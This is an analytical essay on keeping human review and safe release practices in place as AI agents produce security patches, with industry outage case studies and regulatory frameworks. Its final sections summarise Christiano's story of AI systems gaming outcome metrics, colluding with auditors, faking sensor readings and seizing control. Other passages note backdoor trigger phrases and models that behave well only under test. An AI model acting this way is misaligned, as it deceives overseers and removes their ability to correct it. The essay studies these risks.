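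Suppose AI agents send a software company 200 security patches a day. Its ten reviewers can each check 12, so the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 2,400 after 30 days. A patch that arrives then will wait 20 days for its turn, and attackers can use the flaw it fixes in the meantime. Hiring clears a backlog slowly. With 17 reviewers the company could check 204 patches a day, but clearing the 2,400 would take 600 days, or 60 days with 20 reviewers.

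The company could instead release the surplus unread. Suppose 5% of patches are defective and reviewers catch 70% of the defective ones they read. The 80 unread patches contain 4 defective ones. The other 120 contain 6, of which reviewers miss 1.8, so 5.8 defective patches get through each day. If nobody reviewed anything, 10 would. In general:

defective patches released = defect rate × (patches arriving − catch rate × patches read)

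The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Defective patches released per day |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| 400 patches arrive instead of 200 | 15.8 |
| 2.5% of patches are defective instead of 5% | 2.9 |
| Reviewers catch 90% instead of 70% | 4.6 |
| 20 reviewers instead of ten | 3.0 |
| Ten reviewers skim all 200 patches and catch 40% | 6.0 |

Doubling the number of patches nearly triples the number of defective ones released, because reviewers have no time to read the extra patches. Skimming every patch does slightly worse than reading 60% of them carefully. The two would do equally well only if skimming caught 42% of the defective patches.

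Releasing unread patches may be justified. On these figures, 76 of the 80 unread patches immediately close flaws that would otherwise stay open for weeks. The other 4 are defective, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how much harm each of them can do, which the model leaves out.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these partners had already found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them.

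Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security experts, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones.

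Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had patched, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The count of 75 patches understates how quickly maintainers worked. Anthropic follows the usual convention of giving maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and many reports were still well within that period. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers released without announcing them.

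Later figures give a fairer test. The table compares the May totals that The Decoder (2026) reported with those on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November. Both columns cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
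| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about 3. The 90-day period can't explain the whole gap, because by November every report in the first column was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, flaws that maintainers didn't think worth fixing, or flaws they fixed without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so maintainers had to check those themselves.

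Confirmed flaws are also waiting to be reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these, citing limited capacity. Slowing the reports protects maintainers but leaves known flaws open while other people may find them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

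Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's counts of patched flaws disagreed. About five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, but its list of individual findings showed only 202. The backlog is large on either count. The security expert Schneier (2026) had already written in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but that doesn't explain why its two counts disagree.

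Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to companies, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because open-source projects rely on volunteers, who also have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw.

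Better organisation can also raise review capacity. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, checks security advisories (public notices about flaws) before sending alerts based on them. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 checked advisories published in 2026 by late September, up from about 3,500 in each of the three previous years. Yet the average time GitHub took to check an advisory fell from 35 days in an earlier period to about 22 days for those whose fixes showed traces of AI agents, and 19 days for others from the same months. More than half of the drop from 35 to 22 came from maintainers filing more advisories directly on GitHub, which is faster than going through the US government's database. But checking a notice is easier than checking a patch, and these averages leave out advisories still waiting to be checked.

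### A company that doubled its code changes

Reviewers also have to read code changes that aren't security patches. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes they merged. They came close in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written, and changes had become larger.

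Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. Human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, and automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did. But developers didn't revert a larger share of changes or need more follow-up fixes per change.

Reverting a change means undoing it after it has been merged, so a flat revert rate is good evidence that the extra code caused no wave of obvious breakage. The number of failures can still rise as developers merge more changes. If they revert 1% of changes, they undo 10 out of 1,000 and 20 out of 2,000.

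Reverts are also a poor measure of security, because people undo a change only after they notice a problem, and a security hole may cause no visible trouble until an attacker uses it. The incomplete fix in plexus-utils went uncorrected for more than nine years. At the company, the share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, so most of them were less than six months old when the study ended.

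The flat rate has at least two explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught what hurried people missed, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The company could find out by planting known defects and counting how many its reviewers spot.

Public code shows a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author of a change formally reviewed it in AI developers' GitHub projects. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI and was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with them. Among people who run many agents at once, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The 8-point gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

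*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes that a person and an AI wrote together closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote alone.

### How people judge machine-written patches

Reviewers could be too suspicious of AI patches or too trusting. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) tested for suspicion in a controlled experiment, with valid answers from 79 students and 14 professionals. Each participant chose between two patches for each of four real flaws in Java programs. Different language models had written the two patches, and both passed the tests. The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two,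 and let them change their choices.

Participants abandoned their choice 17% of the time when they heard that an AI had written it, and 6% when they heard that a person had. The students accounted for the whole difference. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases either way, although 14 people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

The reasons participants gave matter more for review. Students mentioned security most often, in 49% of their answers. Professionals mentioned it in only 27% and more often cited how easy the patch was to understand (43%). Iannone and colleagues suggest that professionals took security for granted because both patches had passed the tests. That was reasonable here because the researchers had also checked the patches by hand, but it would be a bad habit with AI patches in general, since many pass the obvious test and leave the flaw open. The experiment included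 no defective patches, so it measured people's preferences but not how well they catch mistakes.

Evidence from real projects suggests that reviewers don't catch flawed patches very well. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub by August 2025. Maintainers merged 52% and closed 32% without merging, and the rest were still open. The median time to close was about 0.9 days for changes with clear commit messages (the notes that describe a change) and 1.5 days for those with poor messages.

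Maintainers gave no reason for 39% of the 219 rejections. Another 12% were closed for inactivity. Maintainers cited new bugs or broken features in 11% of rejections and poor design in 6%, but distrust of AI-written code in only 2%. Projects with many open proposals were less likely to merge a new one, which is consistent with their reviewers being overloaded.

Rabbi and colleagues also ran an automated scanner on each change and found that 15% of them introduced at least one possible new weakness. Their breakdown by agent implies that the scanner flagged about 14% of the merged changes and 13% of the rejected ones, so the maintainers' decisions were almost unrelated to the problems the scanner could detect. Some of its alerts are false, which would make a real difference look smaller, and today's agents are much better than those of 2025. Even so, running the scanner before merging would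 have taken very little time.

### Getting more out of each review

A team at Google organises its repairs around reviewers' limited time. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents find and fix faults in the compiler that translates programs for Google's AI chips. Each patch must stay under a set number of lines and include a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, so a maintainer can confirm within seconds that the fault is real. Other agents first check the patch for mistakes, and people see only the most serious fixes that survive. The wider project, which also uses other methods, has resolved more than 142 faults and has 103 more fixes under review.

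Cano and colleagues found small patches far better than large ones, though from experience rather than a controlled comparison. In the queue model, if small patches let each reviewer handle 18 a day instead of 12, defective patches released fall from 5.8 to 3.7 a day. The benefit disappears if agents split each large change into several small ones, because more patches then arrive.

A failing test proves that the fault exists, but not that the patch removes its cause. Including tests may not help a patch get accepted either. Rabbi and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, the odds of being merged were about half as high for AI-written security changes with test code as for those without it. The tests may have been poor, or agents may have written them mainly for difficult changes.

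Ranking patches lets reviewers start with those where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 40 of the 200 daily patches touch sensitive code and contain 5 of the day's 10 defects. If reviewers pick patches at random, they miss an average of 2.9 of those 5 defects. If they read the 40 sensitive patches first, they miss 1.5, and the average number missed across all 200 patches falls from 5.8 to 4.75.

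This requires a ranking that people can trust. Garrity reports that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. When nearly every finding is marked urgent, the ratings don't help reviewers decide what to read first. The Google team gets better rankings by checking whether programs that people use reach the faulty code. A flaw's severity also doesn't show how risky its patch is, since a one-line fix may safely close a critical hole and a fix for a trivial bug may disturb how a program manages memory.

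Ranking can also be gamed, because anyone who wants to get a harmful change through will make it look minor. Random sampling is harder to plan around. Suppose the reviewers spend 10 of their 120 daily reviews on patches picked at random from those they would otherwise skip. If they find 10 or 11 defective patches among the 300 they read in 30 days, and they usually catch 70% of defective patches, the true defect rate is probably around 5%, though anything from 2% to 8% is plausible. That estimate is precise enough to detect a jump to 15% but not a rise to 6%. Sampling stops few defective patches directly, but the owner can use the results to judge whether releasing the others unread is still acceptable.

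For some faults, a computer can check a proof that the patched program behaves correctly for every possible input. In the earlier example of names limited to 256 characters, somebody could prove that `save_name` never writes beyond its space, whichever function calls it. The reviewer would then need to read only the proven statement, which is usually much shorter than the code.

But the statement has to include everything that matters. Otherwise, a patch that rejects every name over 200 characters could pass even though it locks out legitimate users. Most existing programs have no complete description of what they should do. Cano and colleagues found that AI models now make few local slips, such as counting errors, and fail mainly on assumptions that maintainers haven't written down. They recommend writing those assumptions into the program as automatic checks, which takes less work than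 a full proof and also helps human reviewers.

### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

An AI reviewer can read all 200 patches every day, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote them. Suppose it catches 80% of defects in a standard test. If it did as well on the company's patches, it would miss 2 of the day's 10 defects.

Suppose 5 of the 10 defects come from a misunderstanding that both models share, such as mistaking the place where a program crashed for the cause of the crash. If the reviewer catches only 10% of those 5 and 80% of the rest, it catches 4.5 defects in total, a rate of 45%, and misses 5.5. A second copy of the reviewer would hardly help. If it missed the same 4.5 shared defects, 4.7 would remain, compared with 0.4 if the two reviewers each caught 80% of all 10 independently.

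The AI reviewer is still worth having. If people still read 120 of the patches it passes each day, about 3.1 defective patches get through, compared with 5.8 without it. But the company would have expected 1.1 based on the reviewer's test score, and might have cut its human reviewers as a result.

False alarms reduce the benefit further. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 190 sound patches, it produces 9.5 false alarms a day, so about two-thirds of its rejections are wrong. Cano and colleagues write that even a 5% share of false alarms is fatal, because engineers who have wasted hours on them start to ignore the tool.

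Nobody has measured how large the shared blind spot is for patches in general, but the PatchBench results suggest it could be substantial. All 11 agents failed the same 67 of 213 tasks. If each had failed 70% of the tasks independently, they would have had only about 4 failures in common. Part of the overlap arises because some tasks are harder than others, and an agent that can't write a good patch may still recognise a bad one. Even so, an owner can't assume a model from another company will catch what the first one missed.

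People can also pick up the authoring model's mistake if they rely on its explanation of the patch, and participants in Iannone and colleagues' experiment liked patches with clear explanations. Evidence from running the program is less vulnerable to this. If a reviewing agent produces an input that still crashes the patched program, the patch is wrong regardless of either model's assessment. To find out what an AI reviewer adds, the owner should test it on real defects that the authoring model introduced and that were found by other means, because a score on ordinary bugs is weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches mistakes the two models share.

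## Releasing updates without reviewing each one

Some defences change too often for people to review each update. Cloudflare's bot detector, for example, gets a new configuration file every five minutes. The detector's safety depends on automatic checks and on limiting the damage when a faulty update passes them.

Two outages at Cloudflare and one at the security company CrowdStrike show what can happen when those protections are missing. None involved a patch written by AI. The mistakes were ordinary, but they did so much harm because each update went out widely before anyone could see its effects.

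### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

When a request arrives at a website that uses Cloudflare, a machine-learning model gives it a bot score, and the site's owner can block requests that look automated. A file lists the features the model should use. Cloudflare (2025) explains in a post-mortem that it sends this file to its whole network "frequently and rapidly" because attackers change tactics quickly.

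The failure had four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that supplies the list, as part of work to make it more secure and reliable.
2. The query that builds the file asks for the columns of a named table, but doesn't specify which database the table is in. With the old permissions it found one copy of the table. With the new ones it also found the underlying copy, so the file contained duplicate rows.
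3. To run faster, Cloudflare's traffic software reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200.
4. The newer version of the traffic software checked the limit, but its programmers hadn't told it what to do with a file that was too long. It crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

Cloudflare describes the duplication as more than doubling the number of rows, which doesn't fully explain how about 60 features became more than 200.

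The engineers were updating the database gradually, so at first only parts of it returned duplicates. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database answered the query. Websites recovered and then failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence. The first errors appeared at 11:28, but the team didn't focus on restoring an old copy of the file until 13:37. Most traffic was back to normal by 14:30. Outside measurements in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) fit this account.

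Customers on the older version of the traffic software saw no error pages, but the software gave every request a score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while sites that didn't use it noticed nothing.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it checks for attacks. Engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in the amount held, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

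During the release they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they turned it off through a separate configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

Cloudflare used an established command for turning off misbehaving firewall rules, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The software correctly skipped the rule, then failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted 25 minutes.

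The mistake had been in the older traffic software for many years. The newer version didn't have it, partly because it is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents this type of error. The newer version had crashed in November, however. After that outage, Cloudflare had begun to fix how it released configuration changes, but it hadn't finished.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for attacks on customers' computers and receives two kinds of update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program go first to the company's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates about new attack techniques went to all customers at once so the program could respond quickly. CrowdStrike treated these updates as data because they contain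 patterns to look for and no program code.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of this detection method listed 21 inputs to compare with a pattern, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and all the early updates used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read that input.

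On 19 July an update included a real pattern for the 21st item. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's automatic validator approved the update because it was also written to expect 21 items. The program read past the end of a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but couldn't repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later about 99% of the Windows machines were back online.

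CrowdStrike's engineers write these patterns, which are separate from the company's machine-learning models. The outage is still relevant to automated patching because the validator was the main check on each update, and it contained the same mistake as the definition it checked against.

### What each safeguard would have caught

| Safeguard | Cloudflare, November | Cloudflare, December | CrowdStrike |
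|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Would have rejected the long file | Little help, since the command was valid | Existed, but assumed 21 items |
| Staged release | Would have confined the failure to a few servers | Same | Would have confined it to a few computers |
| Automatic rollback | Minutes of disruption instead of hours | Probably a few minutes instead of 25 | Would have stopped the spread but not revived crashed machines |
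| Off switch | Could have let traffic through without bot scores | Set off the fault | No help after a crash |
| Safe default | Keep using the previous file | Ignore the missing results | Skip the faulty pattern |

Staged release would have helped most, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after the second outage, notes that the company already released software in stages and could undo a bad release automatically, but hadn't done the same for configuration. The plan concludes that instant worldwide release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

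A staged release can still deliver bot updates rapidly if the stages are short. Suppose a new file goes to 1% of servers, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, with five minutes between stages. The average server gets it 12 minutes late. If the file crashes every server that loads it and the release stops after the first stage, 1% of servers fail for five minutes, which loses as much service as a three-second worldwide failure. The owner can still build a file every five minutes, because each can start rolling out before the previous one has finished.

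Staging works less well for patches that attackers can read. Attackers can study a security fix as soon as the first 1% of customers have it. If they need only a day to build an exploit, a release spread over a week would leave most customers exposed for days. Cloudflare has an advantage because its updates run on its own servers, where attackers can observe only their effects.

Rollback has a similar drawback, since undoing a security update reopens the hole it closed. It can also restore only what the owner has kept. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a failure caused by the safety programme itself. Cloudflare was automating the manual removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to announce. The new program requested the addresses awaiting deletion but left one value blank, and the receiving software returned all the addresses,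 not only those awaiting deletion.

The program then began deleting the addresses one block after another. Because it worked gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. For some customers, the program had also deleted the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's services, and engineers needed more than four hours to restore the last of them. Tuber and Trumic plan a circuit breaker that stops any process making changes too quickly or too widely. This would help when each deletion is valid on its own and so passes an input check.

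Off switches have to work during an emergency. During the November outage, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach Cloudflare's control panel because its login page used a Cloudflare bot check that was down. Cloudflare says its own security systems also kept staff from reaching tools they needed in both outages. It has since built backup access for 18 key services, and in April 2026 it ran a drill with more than 200 staff.

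The right default when an update fails depends on what the system protects. Cloudflare (2026) reported on 1 May that its software now keeps the last working configuration when it can't read a new one. If no old configuration is available, the bot detector lets traffic through, because an unfiltered website is better than an unreachable one. A system that checks passwords should deny access instead. An attacker can also exploit a filter that lets traffic through when it fails, by finding a request that makes it fail and then sending whatever it would have blocked.

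Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages with automatic rollback, and expects that a repeat of the November mistake would affect only a small percentage of traffic. AI reviewers also check all its code against written rules, and people then review anything the AI flags. One rule bans the command that crashed the newer software in November.

### Harm that raises no error

The owner of a staged release needs a signal for when to stop it. This is usually a count of crashes, failed requests or similar problems, so the rule for continuing an update itself relies on a proxy for harm. The proxy works well for the outages in the table because nearly all the harm showed up as errors.

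In November, Cloudflare's older software answered requests without raising errors but scored every one as coming from a bot. An owner who watched only for error pages would have missed the problem. To catch it, the owner would also have to monitor the scores and stop the release when their distribution changes abruptly.

Small changes are harder to detect, especially in the first stage, which has the least data. Suppose the first servers handle 100,000 requests and normally 1% of them fail. Chance alone moves the expected total of 1,000 failures up or down by about 30. An update that raises the rate to 1.2% adds 200 failures, which will stand out, but one that raises it to 1.02% adds only 20, which look like chance. To detect an effect one-tenth as large with the same confidence, the owner would have to wait for about a hundred times as many requests.

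Updates that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose each new bot file wrongly blocks another 0.01% of honest visitors. No update looks bad compared with the one before, but after a day's 288 updates the detector is blocking nearly another 3% of honest visitors. If the owner keeps a few servers on yesterday's file and investigates any difference above half a percentage point, it will notice after about four hours. As with the frozen copy that exposes slow poisoning, a person then has to work out which differences are improvements.

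An incomplete patch or a credit model that rejects good borrowers may cause harm that produces no signal for months. A waiting period of minutes or hours won't reveal this harm, so the owner has to look for it directly, by attacking the patched program or approving a random sample of the applicants the model rejects.

Exploiters can also manipulate the signal that triggers a rollback. If an update blocks a profitable trick, they might flood the first servers to receive it with requests that fail, so that the system rolls it back. The owner can make this harder by choosing those servers at random and counting only errors from known customers. The owner could also have a person confirm any rollback of a security fix, though this would make those rollbacks slower.

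### Approving a range of changes in advance

A regulator can decide in advance which changes a system's owner may make and which tests they must pass, instead of checking each update after it is written. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. Normally a manufacturer has to apply for permission again when it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, US law has let the manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application and then make the planned changes without reapplying.

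FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the plan's three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which includes how it will collect data and retrain, and the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

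The plan can cover updates that people make and updates that software makes automatically. The guidance isn't binding. Its current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats. Its plan allows it to retrain the software every month on new recordings, provided each version detects at least 95% of irregular heartbeats in a separate test set and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of normal ones. The company can immediately release a version that scores 96% and 8%, but not one that scores 97% and 12%, even if some doctors would prefer it. It also can't use the plan to make the software detect a second disease.

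A company will probably need to submit a new application before releasing a significant change outside its plan. If a device departs from its plan, the FDA can treat it as illegal to sell and have it seized. Under the guidance, test data should also be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

US law also guards against gradual drift between products. Many devices reach the market because they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device has to match the version the FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise one company's software could drift a little from the reviewed version, a competitor's could drift from that, and the last product in the chain might have little in common with anything the FDA examined.

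Change plans suit medicine because nobody is trying to make a heart monitor fail, so its manufacturer can reasonably predict next year's improvements. The owner of a bot detector can't list the changes it will need because attackers may try something new next week. The owner could still commit in advance to tests that every update must pass, such as a limit on the share of honest visitors it blocks.

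### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as models that score people's creditworthiness. The maker has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment whenever somebody substantially modifies the system.

If that applied to every change a system made as it learned, no system that keeps learning could stay on the market. The European Commission's *Recital 128* therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and that the original assessment covered. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the provider to describe these changes in the system's technical documentation. A lender could, for example, document that its model will adjust the weights of 30 listed features within stated limits. If the model later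 started using a 31st, the lender would probably need a new assessment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as credit scoring
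- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices

Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt until someone makes "significant changes in their designs", although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption leaves a gap for systems that learn. If a bank starts using a credit model in November 2027 and retrains it every night, the model may decide very differently after two years, but the bank could argue that its design is the same. The rule on changes determined in advance doesn't settle whether the design has changed, because it is written for systems that have been through an assessment, and this one never has.

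### When safety tests expire

Test results describe a model as it was when tested. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that these results are no longer valid once the model learns from its users.

Its example is an invented coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask. After release, the assistant adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) whenever users accept or reject its answers. Some users object to refusals, and most of them have a legitimate purpose, such as testing their own company's security. Users respond better when the assistant gives in, so the updates make it more likely to do so. After six months it refuses much less often, although nobody has attacked it and no single update removed its safeguards.

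Developers of the most capable models don't yet face the full version of this problem. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that, as of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that permanently learns from everyday use. But the coding company Cursor was already updating its Tab model several times a day. Wilf-Townsend adds that if each customer's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users, and auditing the original would reveal little about any of them. Responsibility for a harmful change would also be harder to assign, because the developer understands the model best but the user's behaviour shaped it.

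The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with a frozen model, whose evaluation it considers valid until the next version. That is reasonable for tests of what the model can do, but tests of whether it resists exploiters can become outdated before then, because exploiters keep learning even if the model doesn't.

One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from the version that passed its tests before the owner must retest it. Suppose the owner sets the limit at 2% of decisions on a fixed set of cases, and each update changes another 0.1%. The model reaches the limit after 20 updates, which takes 20 days with nightly updates but 100 minutes with one every five minutes. If a full test takes a week, an owner updating at the faster rate has to either slow the updates or use a much quicker test most of the time.

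A drift bound also covers only the cases in the test set. If a malicious user teaches the coding assistant to write malware whenever a request contains a certain odd phrase, and no test case contains that phrase, the measured drift is zero.

Continuous testing could help, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model might learn from the tests and behave well only when a request looks like a test. An owner could largely avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, though the model may still learn what tests look like from other sources. The initiative also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned, and designing models so that safety behaviour sits in a part that doesn't learn. A more ambitious idea is to monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and check that they survive each update, though the initiative acknowledges that nobody yet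 has mature tools for this.

### Tight limits can help exploiters

Every limit on change also limits how quickly the owner can respond. Suppose a bot detector may change its decisions on at most 2% of requests between full tests, and a new trick lets through bots that make 5% of requests. The owner can then block only two-fifths of the bots' requests until the next full test, which may be a week away. Exploiters who know about the limit can attack in volumes too large for the owner to block before the next test.

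Exploiters may well know what the update plan allows. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a medical device's planned changes, its tests and the results each version must achieve, which helps doctors decide whether to trust the device. If a fraud detector's owner published the same summary, criminals would learn which tricks the owner can block immediately and which require a new approval.

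The owner could instead limit the harm an update may do. If no update may block more than 0.5% of honest visitors, an update could still block all the new bots at once. The owner would need a reliable sample of honest traffic to enforce this limit, and it doesn't restrict how many bad requests an update may start to allow. That requires a second limit, which can be stricter because loosening a filter is seldom urgent.

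Regulators could also let owners release emergency changes before approval, provided each change expires after a few days unless it passes the full tests. That would reduce how long exploiters can use a new trick, but all three outages began with a fast route that skipped the usual staged release. For an emergency change, skipping advance approval is safer than skipping staged release, which can be done in minutes.

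## Could people lose track of the systems their patches protect?

A staged release stops when the number of errors rises, so an update that merely hides errors will pass. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a short story, "Another (outer) alignment failure story", about a society that makes this mistake on a much larger scale. Each repair is sensible, but together they leave people unable to tell whether anything is wrong.

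### Christiano's story

AI systems run factories, manage investments and plan military defence. Their designs soon become too complicated for people to evaluate, so people judge them by results, such as whether a factory's products sell.

The early failures are small. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until it collapses. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has corrupted the city's communications and everything still looks fine from outside.

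People fix each failure by measuring better. They train financial advisers with a large penalty for any fraud that is discovered later, and they watch the city by satellite. As the world gets more complicated, machines build and run more of the cameras, audits and record-keeping. New regulations keep people safe from criminal drones, but nobody really understands how.

By then the machines' training has long rewarded outcomes that look good on every available check. The machines can get such outcomes by solving problems or, once they control most of the sensors, by faking the readings. Eventually they seize the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and no problem ever appears in the reports.

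### The argument behind the story

The story rests on three premises:

1. **Fixes respond to detected failures.** A failure that nobody notices leads to no penalty and no patch.
2. **Detection comes to depend on the same machines.** People can find out what a factory is making only by asking another AI system, whose training also rewarded an absence of trouble.
3. **Competition rules out slowing down.** For a while people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

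Fixing only detected faults already makes a system's record misleading. Suppose a system has 100 faults and its monitors can detect 90 of them. After the owner fixes those 90, the monitors report nothing. The system is much better, but the lack of reports is no evidence about the other ten. Christiano's machines make this worse because they search for actions that the monitors won't report, much as a model in training finds loopholes in its grader.

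People can also lose their understanding of a system one patch at a time. Suppose people have read all of a program's code, and AI agents then replace a random 2% of it every month. If people read half of the new code, they will have read about 65% of the current version after five years, and the share will eventually settle at 50%. If they read only a tenth of the new code, the share will be about 37% after five years and will eventually settle at 10%. In both cases, the share never falls by more than two percentage points in a month, so there may never be an obvious moment to object.

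### How likely Christiano thought it was

Christiano didn't offer the story as a forecast. In it, the technical problem is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, so he expected something less extreme at least 80% of the time. Multiplying the three figures wouldn't give the probability of the story, because the three factors are connected. For example, a harder problem makes a bad outcome more likely.

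He also thought the story moved a bit too fast. In it, the world goes from already strange to completely transformed by machines in about three years, while he guessed this would take 3 to 30 years. More time would give people, and the AI systems helping them, a better chance of solving the problem.

Some of the unrealistic details make the story too optimistic. Christiano doubted that society would be as competent as the story depicts, and found it plausible that AI systems would commit fraud and theft on a large scale much earlier. He also thought one of the least realistic parts was that the machines keep pursuing what their training rewarded. They might acquire some unrelated goal instead, and he expected failure to come somewhat sooner if they did.

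### Objections and replies

One reader asked why an inspection AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano replied that people would train systems to explain such risks, which would work if people could follow the explanation. The plan must therefore involve something people can't follow, such as interactions between computer systems that are too complicated to predict and too expensive to test. He conceded that this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations.

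Another reader doubted that the machines would become so hard to understand. The reader argued that modern technology is already complicated, yet somebody understands each layer, and that engineers would still have reports on cost and performance. Christiano called this the key question. He worries about people relying on reports about outcomes, because using them to eliminate near misses may only turn those near misses into full disasters.

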